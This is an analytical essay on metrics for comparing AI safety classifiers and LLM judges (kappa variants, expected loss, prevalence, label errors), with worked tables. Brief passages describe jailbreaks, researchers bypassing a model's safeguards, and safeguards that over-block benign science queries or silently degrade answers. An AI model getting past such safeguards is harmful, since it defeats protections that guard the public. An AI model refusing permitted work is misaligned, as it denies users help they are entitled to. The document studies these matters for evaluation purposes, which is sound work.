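Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa when labels are skewed. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, drop it, arguing that it falls sharply when one label dominates. They instead report the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) and Gwet's AC1. PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus 1. AC1 still corrects for chance, but with two categories it estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of items placed in one of the categories,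 averaged over the two raters.

Zhao and colleagues asked two annotators whether the answers in each of 200 pairs were equivalent. The annotators agreed on 92.0% of pairs, which gives a PABAK of 0.840, and AC1 was 0.918. Both called 183 pairs equivalent, but they gave the same label to only one of the other 17. If the only labels were equivalent and not equivalent, Cohen's kappa would be between 0.07 and 0.10. Zhao and colleagues mainly needed to confirm that most pairs were equivalent, and the raw agreement supports that. However, the high PABAK and AC1 don't reflect how little the annotators agreed about the exceptions.

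*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative ratings. Here, agreement would be 96% for "equivalent" and 11% for "not equivalent", under the same assumption about the labels.

For comparing safety classifiers, the substitutes have a worse fault. On Collot and colleagues' test set they rank the dummy that flags nothing above both judges:

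| | Judge A | Judge B | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.379 | 0.416 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.694 | 0.790 | 0.834 |
| AC1 | 0.799 | 0.872 | 0.910 |

PABAK always ranks classifiers in the same order as accuracy, so it has the problem that kappa was meant to solve. AC1 can rank them differently in principle, but *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* finds that AC1 stays very close to raw agreement when the raters agree on only one of the two categories, as happens when a classifier never flags anything.

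*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested three LLM judges on chatbot responses to messages that imitate people with psychosis. The researchers chose kappa over F1 because they expected mostly negative verdicts and considered kappa robust to that imbalance. Each judge answered seven yes/no questions about each of 64 responses, and the judges' kappas against the human consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56.

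A judge can't raise kappa by giving the more common answer every time, but kappa still depends on how common each answer is, which matters when comparing the seven questions. For a majority vote of the three judges, kappa was 0.97 on whether the response failed to recommend professional help and 0.34 on whether it embellished a delusion. Reese and colleagues suggest that kappa was lower on the second question because it is more abstract. That is plausible, but a difference in how often the correct answer was "yes" could also explain part of the gap.

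Pooling questions with different prevalences can also inflate kappa. Suppose two questions have equal numbers of items, and the correct answer is "yes" for 90% of items on the first and 10% on the second. A judge that always answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, without reading any response, has a kappa of 0 on each question but 0.8 when they are pooled. The same can happen when a safety test combines prompt categories that are nearly all harmful with others that are nearly all harmless, so an evaluator should also calculate kappa within each category.

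Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, urge evaluators to report kappa because raw agreement overstates how well judges discriminate. They compared 21 language models as judges that pick the better of two answers. The gap between raw agreement and kappa averaged 38.6 percentage points on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences, and about 10 on RewardBench.

If both raters use each category equally often, chance agreement is lowest when the categories are balanced. Norman and colleagues claim the opposite, that balanced labels raise chance agreement, to explain the larger gap between raw agreement and kappa. With three equally common labels, chance agreement would be 33%, and the best judge's raw agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of about 0.77 instead of the reported 0.511. A likelier cause of the gap is that their raw agreement excludes items that the humans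 called ties. If kappa includes those items, the gap is partly due to the two measures covering different items.

### A defect, or a fact about the population?

For Collot and colleagues, dependence on prevalence is a defect, because they choose a judge on one set and use it on others.

*The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter* (Vach, 2005) takes the opposing view. Kappa compares a classifier with random flagging in a given population, so the comparison changes with the population. Among 10,000 items with 1% prevalence, Judge A would catch 76 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 1,436 false alarms. It would make 1,460 errors, while flagging the same number of items at random would make about 1,582. Kappa is the share of these random-flagging errors that Judge A avoids, which is 0.077. Only about one in 20 flagged items would be harmful, so a moderator would have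 good reason to think the classifier less useful than it was on the test set.

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin took a middle position in 1993. They considered it misleading to compare kappas from different studies without also reporting prevalence and bias, and they derived a formula that connects the quantities:

κ = (PABAK − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

The prevalence index, PI, is the share of items that both raters call positive minus the share that both call negative. The bias index, BI, is the difference between the shares that the two raters call positive. For Judge A, PABAK is 0.694, PI is 0.063 − 0.784 = −0.721, and BI is 0.196 − 0.083 = 0.113. These values give the same kappa as before, 0.379. PI isn't quite the same as prevalence p, because it depends on the classifier's verdicts as well as the gold labels.

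The disagreement is mostly about what kappa should be used for. Someone choosing a classifier for a particular service can recalculate kappa at that service's prevalence of harmful content. For comparisons across test sets, readers should use sensitivity and specificity, since kappa may differ only because the sets contain different shares of harmful content. If a study publishes the four counts for each classifier, readers can calculate sensitivity and specificity, as well as kappa at any prevalence and weight.

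### Do sensitivity and specificity carry over?

Recalculating kappa for a different share of harmful content changes only the proportions of harmful and harmless items. It assumes that each classifier would still catch harmful items and pass harmless ones at the same rates as in the test set. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, a 1988 epidemiology article that discusses kappa's strong dependence on prevalence, also warns that measurement quality may vary.

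Sandoval and Topcu's results suggest that a safety classifier's sensitivity depends on which kinds of violations are common. They tested three classifiers against a policy with an extra rule that a response is unsafe if the chatbot agrees to help with a harmful request, even if it gives no harmful content. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the sensitivity of Llama Guard 3 and Beaver, whose training didn't cover this rule, was about 12 percentage points lower for violations of it than for violations of the rules they were trained on. WildGuard, whose training did cover the rule, caught 91% of violations. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver would therefore have lower sensitivity on a service where chatbots often agree to harmful requests in this way.

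Sensitivity also varies with the type of harm. In the simulated attacks, the share of unsafe material that Llama Guard 3 missed ranged from 10.5% to 40.9% across ten categories.

A change in the mix of harms can reverse a ranking even if prevalence is right. Suppose that 54 of the 83 harmful items in the judges' test set were overt and 29 subtle, and that the judges' hits were divided as follows:

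| | Overt items caught, of 54 | Subtle items caught, of 29 | Sensitivity on this mix | Sensitivity with the mix reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 49 | 14 | 0.759 | 0.631 |
| Judge B | 27 | 20 | 0.566 | 0.623 |

At 25% prevalence and c = 0.5, the simple recalculation gives A a kappa of 0.577 and B a kappa of 0.528. If 29 of every 83 harmful items were overt and 54 subtle, A's kappa would instead be 0.476 and B's 0.577. This split is invented, but it is consistent with the published totals, so B could score higher than A at this prevalence.

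Specificity also varies between datasets. When GPT-5-Nano's labels were the reference, WildGuard wrongly flagged 12.0% of harmless items in PKU-SafeRLHF but 3.8% in WildGuardMix, part of which was used to train it. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.9% and 4.1%, so which classifier had the lower false positive rate depended on the dataset.

These differences matter most when harm is rare, because kappa then depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Test sets may include harmless items that look harmful, while much ordinary traffic is obviously harmless. NVIDIA's classifier wrongly flagged at most 5.8% of items in general question-answering sets, compared with 14.5% for Judge A on its test set. If both judges wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless items in live traffic, and 1% of that traffic were harmful, kappa would be 0.397 for A and 0.309 for B. The simple recalculation gave 0.077 for A and 0.110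 for B, which put B ahead instead.

Norman and colleagues found large changes in judges' performance that a shift in prevalence doesn't explain. Llama 3.3 70B picked the better answer in 89.2% of cases on RewardBench and 66.4% on JudgeBench. It ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench by kappa and twentieth on JudgeBench. The judges were choosing between two answers, not detecting harm, but the results show how much a judge's accuracy can depend on the items it is given.

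An evaluator can partly correct for a new mix of harm types by calculating sensitivity for each type and averaging the results, weighted by each type's share in the target population. This requires enough examples of each type. With 29 items, a sensitivity near 50% is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. The correction doesn't account for items within a type being harder than those in the test set, for example because users have learned to disguise their requests.

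Specificity is much easier to check than sensitivity. At 1% prevalence, a random sample of 500 live items would contain about 495 harmless ones, enough to measure a false-alarm rate like Judge A's to within about 3 percentage points, but only about five harmful ones, too few to check sensitivity.

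## Can the classifier with the higher weighted kappa be the costlier one?

Yes, because weighted kappa measures the share of loss a classifier avoids compared with flagging items at random at the same rate. Random flagging usually causes more loss when the rate is high, so a classifier that flags many items can avoid a larger share of its random loss than its rival does and still cause more loss overall.

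Of the two judges, the one with the higher weighted kappa has the higher loss when c is 0.7, which makes a miss about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The table scales the losses so that a miss counts as 0.7 and a false alarm as 0.3.

| Per 1,000 items, c = 0.7 | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 20 | 36 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Random loss | 100.6 | 83.3 |
| Loss avoided | 46.7 | 37.4 |
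| Expected loss | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.464 | 0.449 |

Judge A has the higher weighted kappa but causes 17% more loss.

A makes 64 more false alarms than B and 16 fewer misses, so its total loss is lower only if a miss is more than 64/16 = 4 times as bad as a false alarm (c above 0.8). But A has the higher weighted kappa once c exceeds 0.651, where a miss is 1.87 times as bad. A team that considers a miss two or three times as bad as a false alarm and picks the classifier with the higher weighted kappa will therefore pick the one with the higher loss. The figure of 4 is an estimate from 83 harmful items, and a paired interval for the difference in loss would show how uncertain it is.

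The average kappa can also be higher for the classifier with the higher average loss. Over c from 0.5 to 1, A has a higher average kappa than B (0.507 versus 0.459) but also a higher average loss (48.25 versus 44.25 per 1,000 items).

### How the flag rate changes the benchmark

With losses that add up to 1, the random loss per item is

random loss = cp + (1 − c − p)Q

The term in brackets is positive when a miss counts for fewer than q/p false alarms, or about 11 on the judges' test set. In that range, a higher flag rate raises the random loss, so A, which flags more often, has an easier benchmark to beat than B. If a miss counts for more than q/p false alarms, A has the harder benchmark. At exactly q/p, weighted kappa equals J and the random loss doesn't depend on the flag rate, so kappa ranks classifiers in the same order as expected loss.

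A classifier's expected loss is its random loss times (1 − κ). If one of two classifiers has both the higher kappa and the higher expected loss, its random loss must also be higher. The loss it avoids, pqJ, is its random loss times κ, so if both classifiers do better than chance, its J must be higher too, as Judge A's is. This can't happen if both classifiers flag equally often, because their random losses are then equal.

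The conflict persists at other prevalences. A has the higher weighted kappa when (p/q) × (L/L′) is above 0.169, but the lower expected loss only when it is above 0.362. If 1% of items were harmful, A would have the higher weighted kappa once a miss was 16.7 times as bad as a false alarm, but the lower expected loss only once it was more than 36 times as bad.

### Would allowing everything be cheaper?

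A service can also run no classifier and let all content through, which has the same result as the dummy that flags nothing. At c = 0.5, this loses 41.5 per 1,000 items on the judges' test set, compared with 76.5 for A and 52.5 for B, so both judges do more damage than no classifier even though their kappas are positive.

Switching a classifier on removes one miss for each hit and adds its false alarms. It beats allowing everything only if hits × L is greater than false alarms × L′, or

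L/L′ > false alarms / hits

The break-even ratio is 133/63 = 2.11 for A and 69/47 = 1.47 for B. Equivalently, the weighting index c must be greater than the share of flags that are wrong.

Flagging everything results in a smaller loss than using a classifier when L/L′ exceeds the classifier's correct passes divided by its misses, which is 39.2 for A and 23.6 for B. The next table measures loss in false alarms, so the loss from flagging everything is 917 at every value of L/L′.

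| A miss costs | Allow everything | Judge A | Judge B | Cheapest option | Higher weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 83 | 153 | 105 | Allow everything | B (0.416 to 0.379) |
| 2 | 166 | 173 | 141 | B | A (0.448 to 0.443) |
| 3 | 249 | 193 | 177 | B | A (0.492 to 0.458) |
| 5 | 415 | 233 | 249 | A | A (0.546 to 0.474) |
| 10 | 830 | 333 | 429 | A | A (0.607 to 0.489) |
| 50 | 4,150 | 1,133 | 1,869 | Flag everything | A (0.678 to 0.505) |

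Weighted kappa is most misleading in the second row. When a miss is as bad as two false alarms, A has the higher kappa, yet the service would be better off with no classifier than with A.

Break-even ratios rise steeply as harmful content gets rarer. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same and prevalence is 1%, A is worth running only if a miss is more than 18.9 times as bad as a false alarm, and B only if it is more than 13.2 times as bad.

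### Dividing by the best constant decision

Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends a different denominator. The normalised expected cost is the classifier's expected loss divided by the loss from allowing everything or flagging everything, whichever is lower. A value above 1 means the classifier is worse than the better of those two constant decisions. When a miss is counted as twice as bad as a false alarm, the value is 1.04 for A and 0.85 for B. The denominator is the same for every classifier tested on the same items, so this measure always ranks them by expected loss.

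The idea is older than Ferrer's paper. *Anytime Induction of Low-cost, Low-error Classifiers* (2014) credits Turney with proposing in 1995 that researchers divide average cost by a "standard cost" based on the errors of a classifier that always gives the most common answer.

Ferrer's objection to the F-score also applies to weighted kappa. The F-score's denominator includes the flag rate, so if two systems have the same expected cost, the one that flags more gets the better score, whether or not its flags are right. In one of Ferrer's examples, 100 of 1,000 items are positive, and a system makes 10 misses and 90 false alarms. A system that never flagged anything would make the same number of errors, 100. Yet the first system's F1 is 0.64, and its Cohen's kappa would be 0.59, which many readers would consider respectable.

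*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) strongly recommends expected cost for all classification tasks. The theoretical case comes from decision theory. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) explains that basic requirements of rational decision-making imply that an agent has a set of utilities and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) starts from the more practical premise that people who optimise a classifier usually want to minimise its total cost. On either view, comparing a classifier with random flagging at the same rate is relevant only if someone might actually flag at random.

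### What chance correction is good for

Chmura Kraemer and colleagues recommend weighted kappa as a measure of validity, and correcting for chance makes sense for that purpose. Weighted kappa measures how well a classifier separates harmful items from harmless ones at its flagging rate, which expected loss doesn't measure. At c = 0.5, allowing everything has a lower expected loss than using either judge. That is a good reason to install neither, but a researcher can't use it to determine which judge has learned to recognise harm.

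Random flagging is also the right benchmark when the flag rate is fixed in advance. Suppose a team of moderators reads 116 of every 1,000 messages. Without a classifier, it could pick the 116 at random. All classifiers set to flag 116 messages have the same random loss, so weighted kappa and expected loss rank them in the same order.

Comparing the classifiers at 116 flags each would require raising A's cut-off, because A flags 196 items and B already flags 116. The published counts don't show how many harmful items A would still catch. Randomly discarding A's flags until 116 remained would leave about 37 hits, compared with B's 47. A higher cut-off should do better, because it would discard the flags with the lowest scores. If an evaluator can adjust the cut-offs, matching the flag rates on separate labelled items removes the conflict between kappa and cost.

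### Where the weights come from

Expected loss avoids the random benchmark but still needs a value for L/L′, which even in medicine is mostly a matter of judgement. *Asymptotic Confidence Intervals for the Difference and the Ratio* accepts that the losses can't be determined and replaces them with the importance a clinician attaches to each error.

An evaluator can sometimes calculate the ratio from the costs of individual outcomes. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses a cost model from 1922 in which every positive verdict has an immediate cost, even when it is right. A safety classifier whose flags go to human reviewers fits this model. L is then how much more a miss costs than a hit, and L′ is how much more a false alarm costs than a correct pass. Suppose each review costs 1 unit, a false alarm costs a further unit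 because it delays an innocent user's message, and a miss costs 10. L is then 10 − 1 = 9 and L′ is 2. The ratio is 4.5, which gives Judge A a slightly lower cost than Judge B.

L′ depends mainly on what happens after a flag. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first screens conversations using a classifier that needs little compute, then passes only the flagged ones to a more accurate classifier. The company notes that the first classifier can have more false alarms because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

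Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has another way to reduce the harm from false alarms. A less capable Claude model answers the flagged request, and the user sees a notice. At first, Anthropic didn't tell users when its safeguards limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. It reversed this after complaints and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Users can work around a false alarm they know about, but one that worsens an answer without their knowledge may harm them much more.

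### The false-alarm rates that developers accept

Some developers set a ceiling on false alarms and catch as much harm as they can beneath it, which avoids stating a cost ratio. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes this approach for classifiers that protect Claude against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers chose the cut-offs that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

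- at most 0.5 percentage points more false alarms on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations
- at most 5% false alarms on single-turn WildChat prompts
- at most 5 percentage points more false alarms on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful

On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), this increase and 23% more computation limited the system's practicality. The newer system refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

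For Fable 5, Anthropic accepted far more interventions. At launch, Anthropic described the safeguards as deliberately cautious and said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because it includes correct flags, a flag leads to a response from a weaker model instead of a refusal, and a long session gives the classifier many chances to flag something. For example, with a false-alarm rate of 0.25% per message and independent errors, about 5% of 20-message sessions would have at least one false alarm.

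The break-even rule gives a rough estimate of the cost ratio that such figures imply. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier catches it. If the classifier flags 5% of sessions, it raises 499 false alarms, so it is worth running only if a miss is more than 499 times as bad as a false alarm. If it flags 0.05%, a miss needs to be only more than 4 times as bad. The one in 10,000 is an assumption, but any similarly small share would imply that a developer who accepts a 5% flag rate considers a miss hundreds of times as bad as a false alarm.

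Anthropic's explanations fit this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifiers block anyway. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and at launch it blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) justifies the biology restrictions by saying that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic".

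In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules and cut biology-related interventions by about 85%. If nearly all the earlier interventions were false alarms and the new classifier catches as much harm, the break-even ratio also fell by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful content and risky research, but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate, so outsiders can't calculate the change in expected loss or weighted kappa.

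### Harms of different severity

Both measures treat every miss as equally harmful, which can be far from true. In a dispute in June 2026, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities, so by its account the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but a miss does do less damage if the attacker could easily get the same help elsewhere.

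Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how little effort they take to use, and how easily others can find them. Two jailbreaks that a classifier misses could differ greatly on all four.

If severity varies, L in the formula should be the average loss from the items a classifier misses, which may differ between classifiers. If every miss counts as five false alarms, Judge A's loss is 233 and Judge B's is 249. But if one of the items that A misses and B catches counted as more than 21 false alarms instead of 5, B would have the lower loss.

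An evaluator can deal with this by giving each category of harm its own weight. Suppose 73 of the 83 harmful items were harassment and 10 were requests for help with weapons, and the judges' misses were divided as follows. The split is invented but matches the published totals.

| | Cost of a miss | Judge A's misses | Judge B's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, 73 items | 5 | 16 | 35 |
| Weapons, 10 items | 50 | 4 | 1 |
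| Loss from misses | | 280 | 225 |
| Loss from false alarms | | 133 | 69 |
| Total loss | | 413 | 294 |

B now has a much lower loss. Assigning every miss the average severity of all 83 harmful items, about 10.4, would have made A's loss lower instead, at 341 compared with 444 for B.

If weighted kappa uses the same category weights, the random loss becomes (1 − Q) times the total severity of the harmful items, plus Q times the number of harmless ones. Kappa is then 0.528 for A and 0.662 for B, so here the classifier with the higher kappa also has the lower loss.

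Ten weapons requests are too few to show that B catches more of them, and the most severe categories tend to be the rarest. An evaluator who cares mostly about one category should report the misses in that category separately instead of leaving them in a total that harassment dominates.

### Errors that don't simply add up

Expected loss adds up the cost of each error as if errors didn't affect one another, an assumption that can fail when attackers retry. Suppose each of the 83 harmful items came from a different person, who would reword the request up to ten times until it got through. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, A would stop about five of the 83 people and B almost none. A's advantage would shrink from 16 fewer misses to five fewer successful attackers, and its 64 extra false alarms would be worthwhile only if a successful attacker cost more than about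 13 false alarms. Real attempts aren't independent, and a service can suspend someone after several flags. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can also reuse or publish it, so one miss on the test set can correspond to thousands of misses in use.

When review capacity is limited, decisions share a fixed quota, which Flores and colleagues distinguish from independent decisions. If moderators can review only 100 flags per 1,000 items and pick them at random, they will find about 32 harmful items among A's flags and 41 among B's. A's higher sensitivity no longer helps because its false alarms take up more of the reviews.

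False alarms also affect some users more than others. The average rate was under 5% of sessions, but the rate was much higher for people who asked Fable 5 about science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards reduced the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 answered itself, 17.6% on tasks that went to the weaker model, and 22.0% overall, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

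Ten false alarms for one biologist may do more damage than one each for ten people, because the biologist may stop using the product. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Two classifiers with the same error counts, and therefore the same kappa and expected loss, could differ greatly in how concentrated their false alarms are among users. An evaluator can detect this difference by calculating the false-alarm rate for each user group or topic.

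Different users can also justify different weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is for everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that can apply for access to do beneficial work in those fields. Harmful requests are presumably rarer among verified organisations, and false alarms do them more harm. Both differences lower (p/q) × (L/L′), so a classifier worth running for the general public may not be worth running for them.

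### Reporting a range of weights

A team that can't agree on one cost ratio can often agree on a range. Flores and colleagues recommend comparing classifiers over a bounded range of plausible ratios, because choosing a single ratio requires more knowledge than most evaluators have, and averaging over all possible ratios includes many that nobody would defend. They surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy, which fixes the ratio at 1, was the most common metric at two of the conferences.

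For two classifiers with fixed cut-offs, a team only needs to check the ends of its range for how many false alarms a miss is worth. A's expected loss minus B's is 64 − 80c per 1,000 items, which is linear in c, so if one classifier has the lower expected loss at both ends of the range, it also does everywhere in between. A team that values a miss at between 5 and 20 false alarms should choose A, and one that values it at between 2 and 3.5 should choose B. A range of 2 to 10 includes the break-even point of 4, so the team has to narrow it or say how likely the different values are.

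*Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* takes the second approach and describes uncertain costs with a probability distribution. The result can depend on which quantity is averaged. Suppose a team thinks there is an 80% chance that a miss costs as much as 2 false alarms and a 20% chance that it costs as much as 20. The average is 5.6 false alarms, which gives A the lower expected cost. But the corresponding values of c, 0.667 and 0.952, average 0.724, which favors B. Averaging c goes wrong here because c scales the two losses to add up to 1, which understates the losses in the case where a miss is very bad. If the team knows roughly what a false alarm costs and is unsure only about misses, it should average the cost of a miss.

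For the two judges, a short table gives a reader everything needed to apply a different weight:

| A miss costs | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.47 false alarms | Allow everything |
| 1.47 to 4 | Judge B |
| 4 to 39.2 | Judge A |
| More than 39.2 | Flag everything |

These limits apply at 8.3% prevalence, where q/p is 11.05. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the limits change in proportion to q/p. At 1% prevalence they become about 13, 36 and 351.

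## What if the human labels are wrong or disputed?

The comparison so far treats every gold label as correct, as Collot and colleagues do with their test set. A wrong label therefore makes a correct verdict count as an error and a verdict that repeats the mistake count as a success.

In medicine, a gold standard is a more definitive test than the ones under evaluation. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, describe the ideal gold standard as error-free. But they cite a finding that about a third of articles evaluating diagnostic tests had no well-defined gold standard. The gold standard can vary even for one disease. The malaria study used PCR, but *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* notes that evaluations of new malaria tests use expert microscopy.

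Among the 300 malaria patients, using microscopy as the gold standard would have lowered the rapid test's specificity from 0.863 to 0.747 and its Cohen's kappa from 0.723 to 0.470. The test would have had 64 apparent false alarms, but 40 of them were infections that PCR detected and microscopy missed.

No laboratory test can settle whether a message is harmful. The gold label is usually a majority vote of people applying a policy, so a different policy, set of annotators or cut-off would give different labels. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, distinguishes whether a reference is accurate from whether it measures the right thing. An expert's reading of an X-ray is a good reference for what the X-ray shows, but a poorer one for whether the patient has the disease. Similarly, a vote may be a good reference for what a policy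 forbids without showing what would cause harm. When the reference is imperfect, the preferred terms in *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* are "positive and negative agreement" rather than sensitivity and specificity.

The voting rule also affects prevalence. Walter and Irwig give data from three radiologists who each checked chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lung lining. At least one radiologist saw it in 10.6% of the workers, at least two in 4.5%, and all three in 2.0%.

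### How much do raters disagree about harm?

Islam and colleagues had two native Bengali speakers independently label 300 chatbot responses on four levels, from refusal to fully harmful. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.286 on the four levels and 0.586 after the researchers combined the levels into safe and unsafe. On the safe/unsafe labels, the Claude judge's kappa was 0.666 with the first annotator and 0.557 with the second. If about half the responses were unsafe, each of the three safe/unsafe kappas is uncertain by about 0.09 either way, so their order could be partly due to chance.

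Islam and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a subjective boundary between partly and fully harmful responses. That boundary can't explain the 0.586, because both levels count as unsafe. The annotators must also have disagreed about which responses were harmful at all.

The choice of cut-off can reverse a result. When partly harmful responses were counted as unsafe, the chatbots gave unsafe answers to 63.3% of prompts in formal Bengali and 50.4% of direct prompts in English. When only fully harmful responses were counted, the rates were 13.5% for formal Bengali and 18.7% for direct English.

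Disagreement also depends on the type of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six language models whether chatbot responses were safe. They used 300 responses about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 about more obvious harms such as violence. They also translated all the responses into five other languages. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and works with any number of raters. Alpha was between −0.04 and −0.01 for the 300 responses about decisions and advice, and between 0.42 and 0.61 for the 56 about more obvious harms, depending on the language.

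This study had no human labels, so it can't show which judges were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the English responses in the first group unsafe, and its stated reason was that a language model shouldn't give such advice. That is a policy, so Haiku would look like the best judge or the worst depending on whether the human annotators shared it.

### Label errors when harm is rare

Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are truly harmful. Annotators catch 90% of the harmful items and wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. They label 90 harmful items correctly but mark 99 harmless items as harmful, so 52% of the "harmful" labels are wrong.

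Suppose classifier X has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and its errors are independent of the annotators' errors. X flags 81 of the 90 items correctly labelled harmful and about 5 of the 99 items wrongly labelled harmful. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 86/189, or 0.455, instead of 0.90. Its apparent specificity is 0.949, close to the true 0.95.

The same annotators and classifier give very different results at other prevalences:

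| Truly harmful share | "Harmful" labels that are wrong | X's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 0.120 |
| 1% | 52% | 0.455 |
| 8.3% | 11% | 0.807 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.891 |

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* finds a similar effect on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between verdicts and labels. A classifier with sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 can score close to zero when the reference labels are imperfect and the classes are very unbalanced.

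Having a second annotator check the items labeled "harmful" reduces this problem with little extra work, since the example has only 189 of them. If the second annotator has the same error rates as the first and errs independently, keeping only the "harmful" labels they agree on leaves 81 harmful items and about one harmless one. X's apparent sensitivity then rises to 0.89. The benefit is smaller if the mistakes are on borderline items, because the second annotator may well repeat them.

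### Independent errors mostly shrink the differences

If the annotators' errors are independent of the classifiers' errors, they reduce every classifier's Youden's J by the same factor. Let p* and q* be the shares of items labelled harmful and harmless, and let J_L be the annotators' own J, measured against the truth. Then

apparent J = true J × pqJ_L / (p*q*)

At 1% prevalence, the factor in the example is 0.475, so differences in J shrink by more than half but the ranking stays the same.

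Label errors can change which classifier has the higher weighted kappa, because they also change the apparent prevalence. Judge A had the higher weighted kappa when (p/q) × (L/L′) was above 0.169. If the label errors are independent, the same rule applies with p*/q* in place of p/q, where p* is the share of items labelled harmful. Suppose the judges' published labels were correct, and new annotators caught 90% of the harmful items but wrongly marked 10% of the harmless ones. The share labelled harmful would double from 8.3% to 16.6%. B leads in Cohen's kappa under the published labels, 0.416 to 0.379, but A would lead under the new ones, 0.252 to 0.245. Annotators who mark too many items as harmful therefore favour the classifier that flags more.

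### Errors that a classifier shares with the annotators

A classifier trained on labels from similar annotators may learn their mistakes. Suppose a second classifier, Y, is worse than X on both harmful and harmless items but repeats many of the annotators' mistakes. It flags 70 of the 99 items they wrongly marked as harmful and misses all 10 harmful items they missed.

| Per 10,000 items | Classifier X | Classifier Y |
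|---|---|---|
| True misses, of 100 | 10 | 20 |
| True false alarms, of 9,900 | 495 | 594 |
| True Cohen's kappa | 0.250 | 0.193 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 0.455 | 0.794 |
| Apparent specificity | 0.949 | 0.947 |
| Apparent Cohen's kappa | 0.199 | 0.328 |

Y appears much better, though X has the higher true weighted kappa at every c. A larger test set would only make the wrong result look more certain.

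Shared errors can also make a single test look better than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* describes a test with a true sensitivity of 80% and a reference that detects half of infections and has no false positives. If the two err independently, the test's apparent sensitivity is still 80%. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected people, the apparent sensitivity rises to 96%.

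A classifier shares errors with the reference labels most directly when it votes on them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used the majority vote of three classifiers to rate chatbots. Scoring one of those classifiers against the same vote would be misleading, because its own output is part of the reference. Even if all three chose between two labels at random with equal probability, each would agree with the majority 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.5.

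A majority can also outvote a classifier that applies a different policy. On questions about fraud and scams, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of responses, while Llama Guard flagged 14.8% and WildGuard 16.2%. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran ShieldGemma with policies on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, none of which is specifically about fraud. Many of its apparent misses could be responses that its policies allow.

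### Relabelling the disputed items

An evaluator who can't check every label can ask a better-qualified adjudicator to check only the items on which the two classifiers disagree. If the adjudicator is always right, this gives the exact difference between the classifiers in misses, false alarms and expected loss, because items on which they agree add the same loss to both.

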